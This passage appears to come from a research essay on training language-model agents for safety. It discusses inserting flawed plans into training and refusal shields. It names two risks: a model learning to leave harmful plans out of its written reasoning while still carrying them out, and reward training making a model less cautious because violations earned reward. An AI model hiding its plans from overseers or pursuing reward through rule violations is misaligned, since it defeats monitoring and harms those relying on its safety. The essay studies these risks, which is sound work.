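Dangerous situations are also much easier to create with text. Designers can write the beginning of a bad plan and let the model continue it, rather than wait for the model to produce one. This could fill coverage gaps with little effort, as the synthetic near-collisions did for the robot teams. The inserted plans have to somewhat resemble the agent's own mistakes, though Peng and colleagues found that flawed reasoning from a different family of models worked about as well.

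Penalizing a harmful plan that the model abandons would be equivalent to penalizing the robot's slips, but with the added risk that the model learns to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and still carry it out. None of the experiments above penalized abandoned plans, so they don't show how large this risk is.

A language model is trained on text about rules and dangers before it begins to act. Shen's starting model already completed most of the restricted computing tasks safely. Training on task reward then made it less cautious because violations earned reward. A shield that refused extra requests would remove that incentive, so it might preserve the model's existing caution. The shield might not make the model more cautious unless refused requests also carried a penalty. Shen's tasks could test this if the service refused extra requests during training and accepted them again afterwards.
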